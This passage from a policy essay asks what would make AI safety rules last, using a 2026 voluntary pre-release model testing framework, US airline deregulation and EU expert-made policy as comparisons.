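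The framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 has the weakest foundations. Under it, companies voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in October that the arrangement had become a licensing system in practice, because officials had also forced or asked companies to hold models back. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

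The framework's main defender is the administration that created it. Most voters want safety testing, but they can't easily defend arrangements they aren't allowed to see. A future president could drop the framework as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order. The companies might defend it if early access spared them sudden orders to withdraw a product. They would then want it to stay predictable, though they wouldn't necessarily want the tests to be harder to pass.

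### Expert policies that lasted

A policy can last for decades without a popular movement behind it. The Montreal Protocol and the deregulation of American airlines, one of Patashnik's main cases, both have. From 1938 a federal board controlled which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Economists argued that this kept fares high, and pointed out that airlines flying only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged much less. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised their case in hearings in 1975. Alfred Kahn, an economist, became the board's chairman in 1977 and began to loosen its rules, and Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

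No mass movement pushed for airline deregulation, and most of the large airlines initially opposed it, but it is still in place nearly fifty years later. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, so no agency was left to run the old system. New airlines grew up that could not have existed under the old rules, and the established ones spent heavily on networks built around hub airports. Most of the industry soon had more to lose from a return to the old rules than from continued deregulation.

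Airline passengers could see that tickets were cheaper, but AI safety rules offer no such visible benefit. Some groups could still come to defend the rules. Independent auditors would want companies to keep paying for audits, and a developer that had spent heavily on safety would not want careless rivals to undercut it. Auditors might also defend useless tests that made them money, so legislators would need some way to check the auditors.

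Scharpf notes that for decades hardly anyone questioned the legitimacy of expert-made policy in European integration, because European rules on matters such as trade and product standards rarely hurt interests that voters cared much about. That changed as the European Union took on jobs, social policy and security. Rules on testing AI models could likewise last for years if they cost little and most people never noticed them. A pause in AI development would affect jobs, savings and products that a billion people use, so it would be controversial from the start. Its supporters would need a clear public mandate and people prepared to defend it after the next election.
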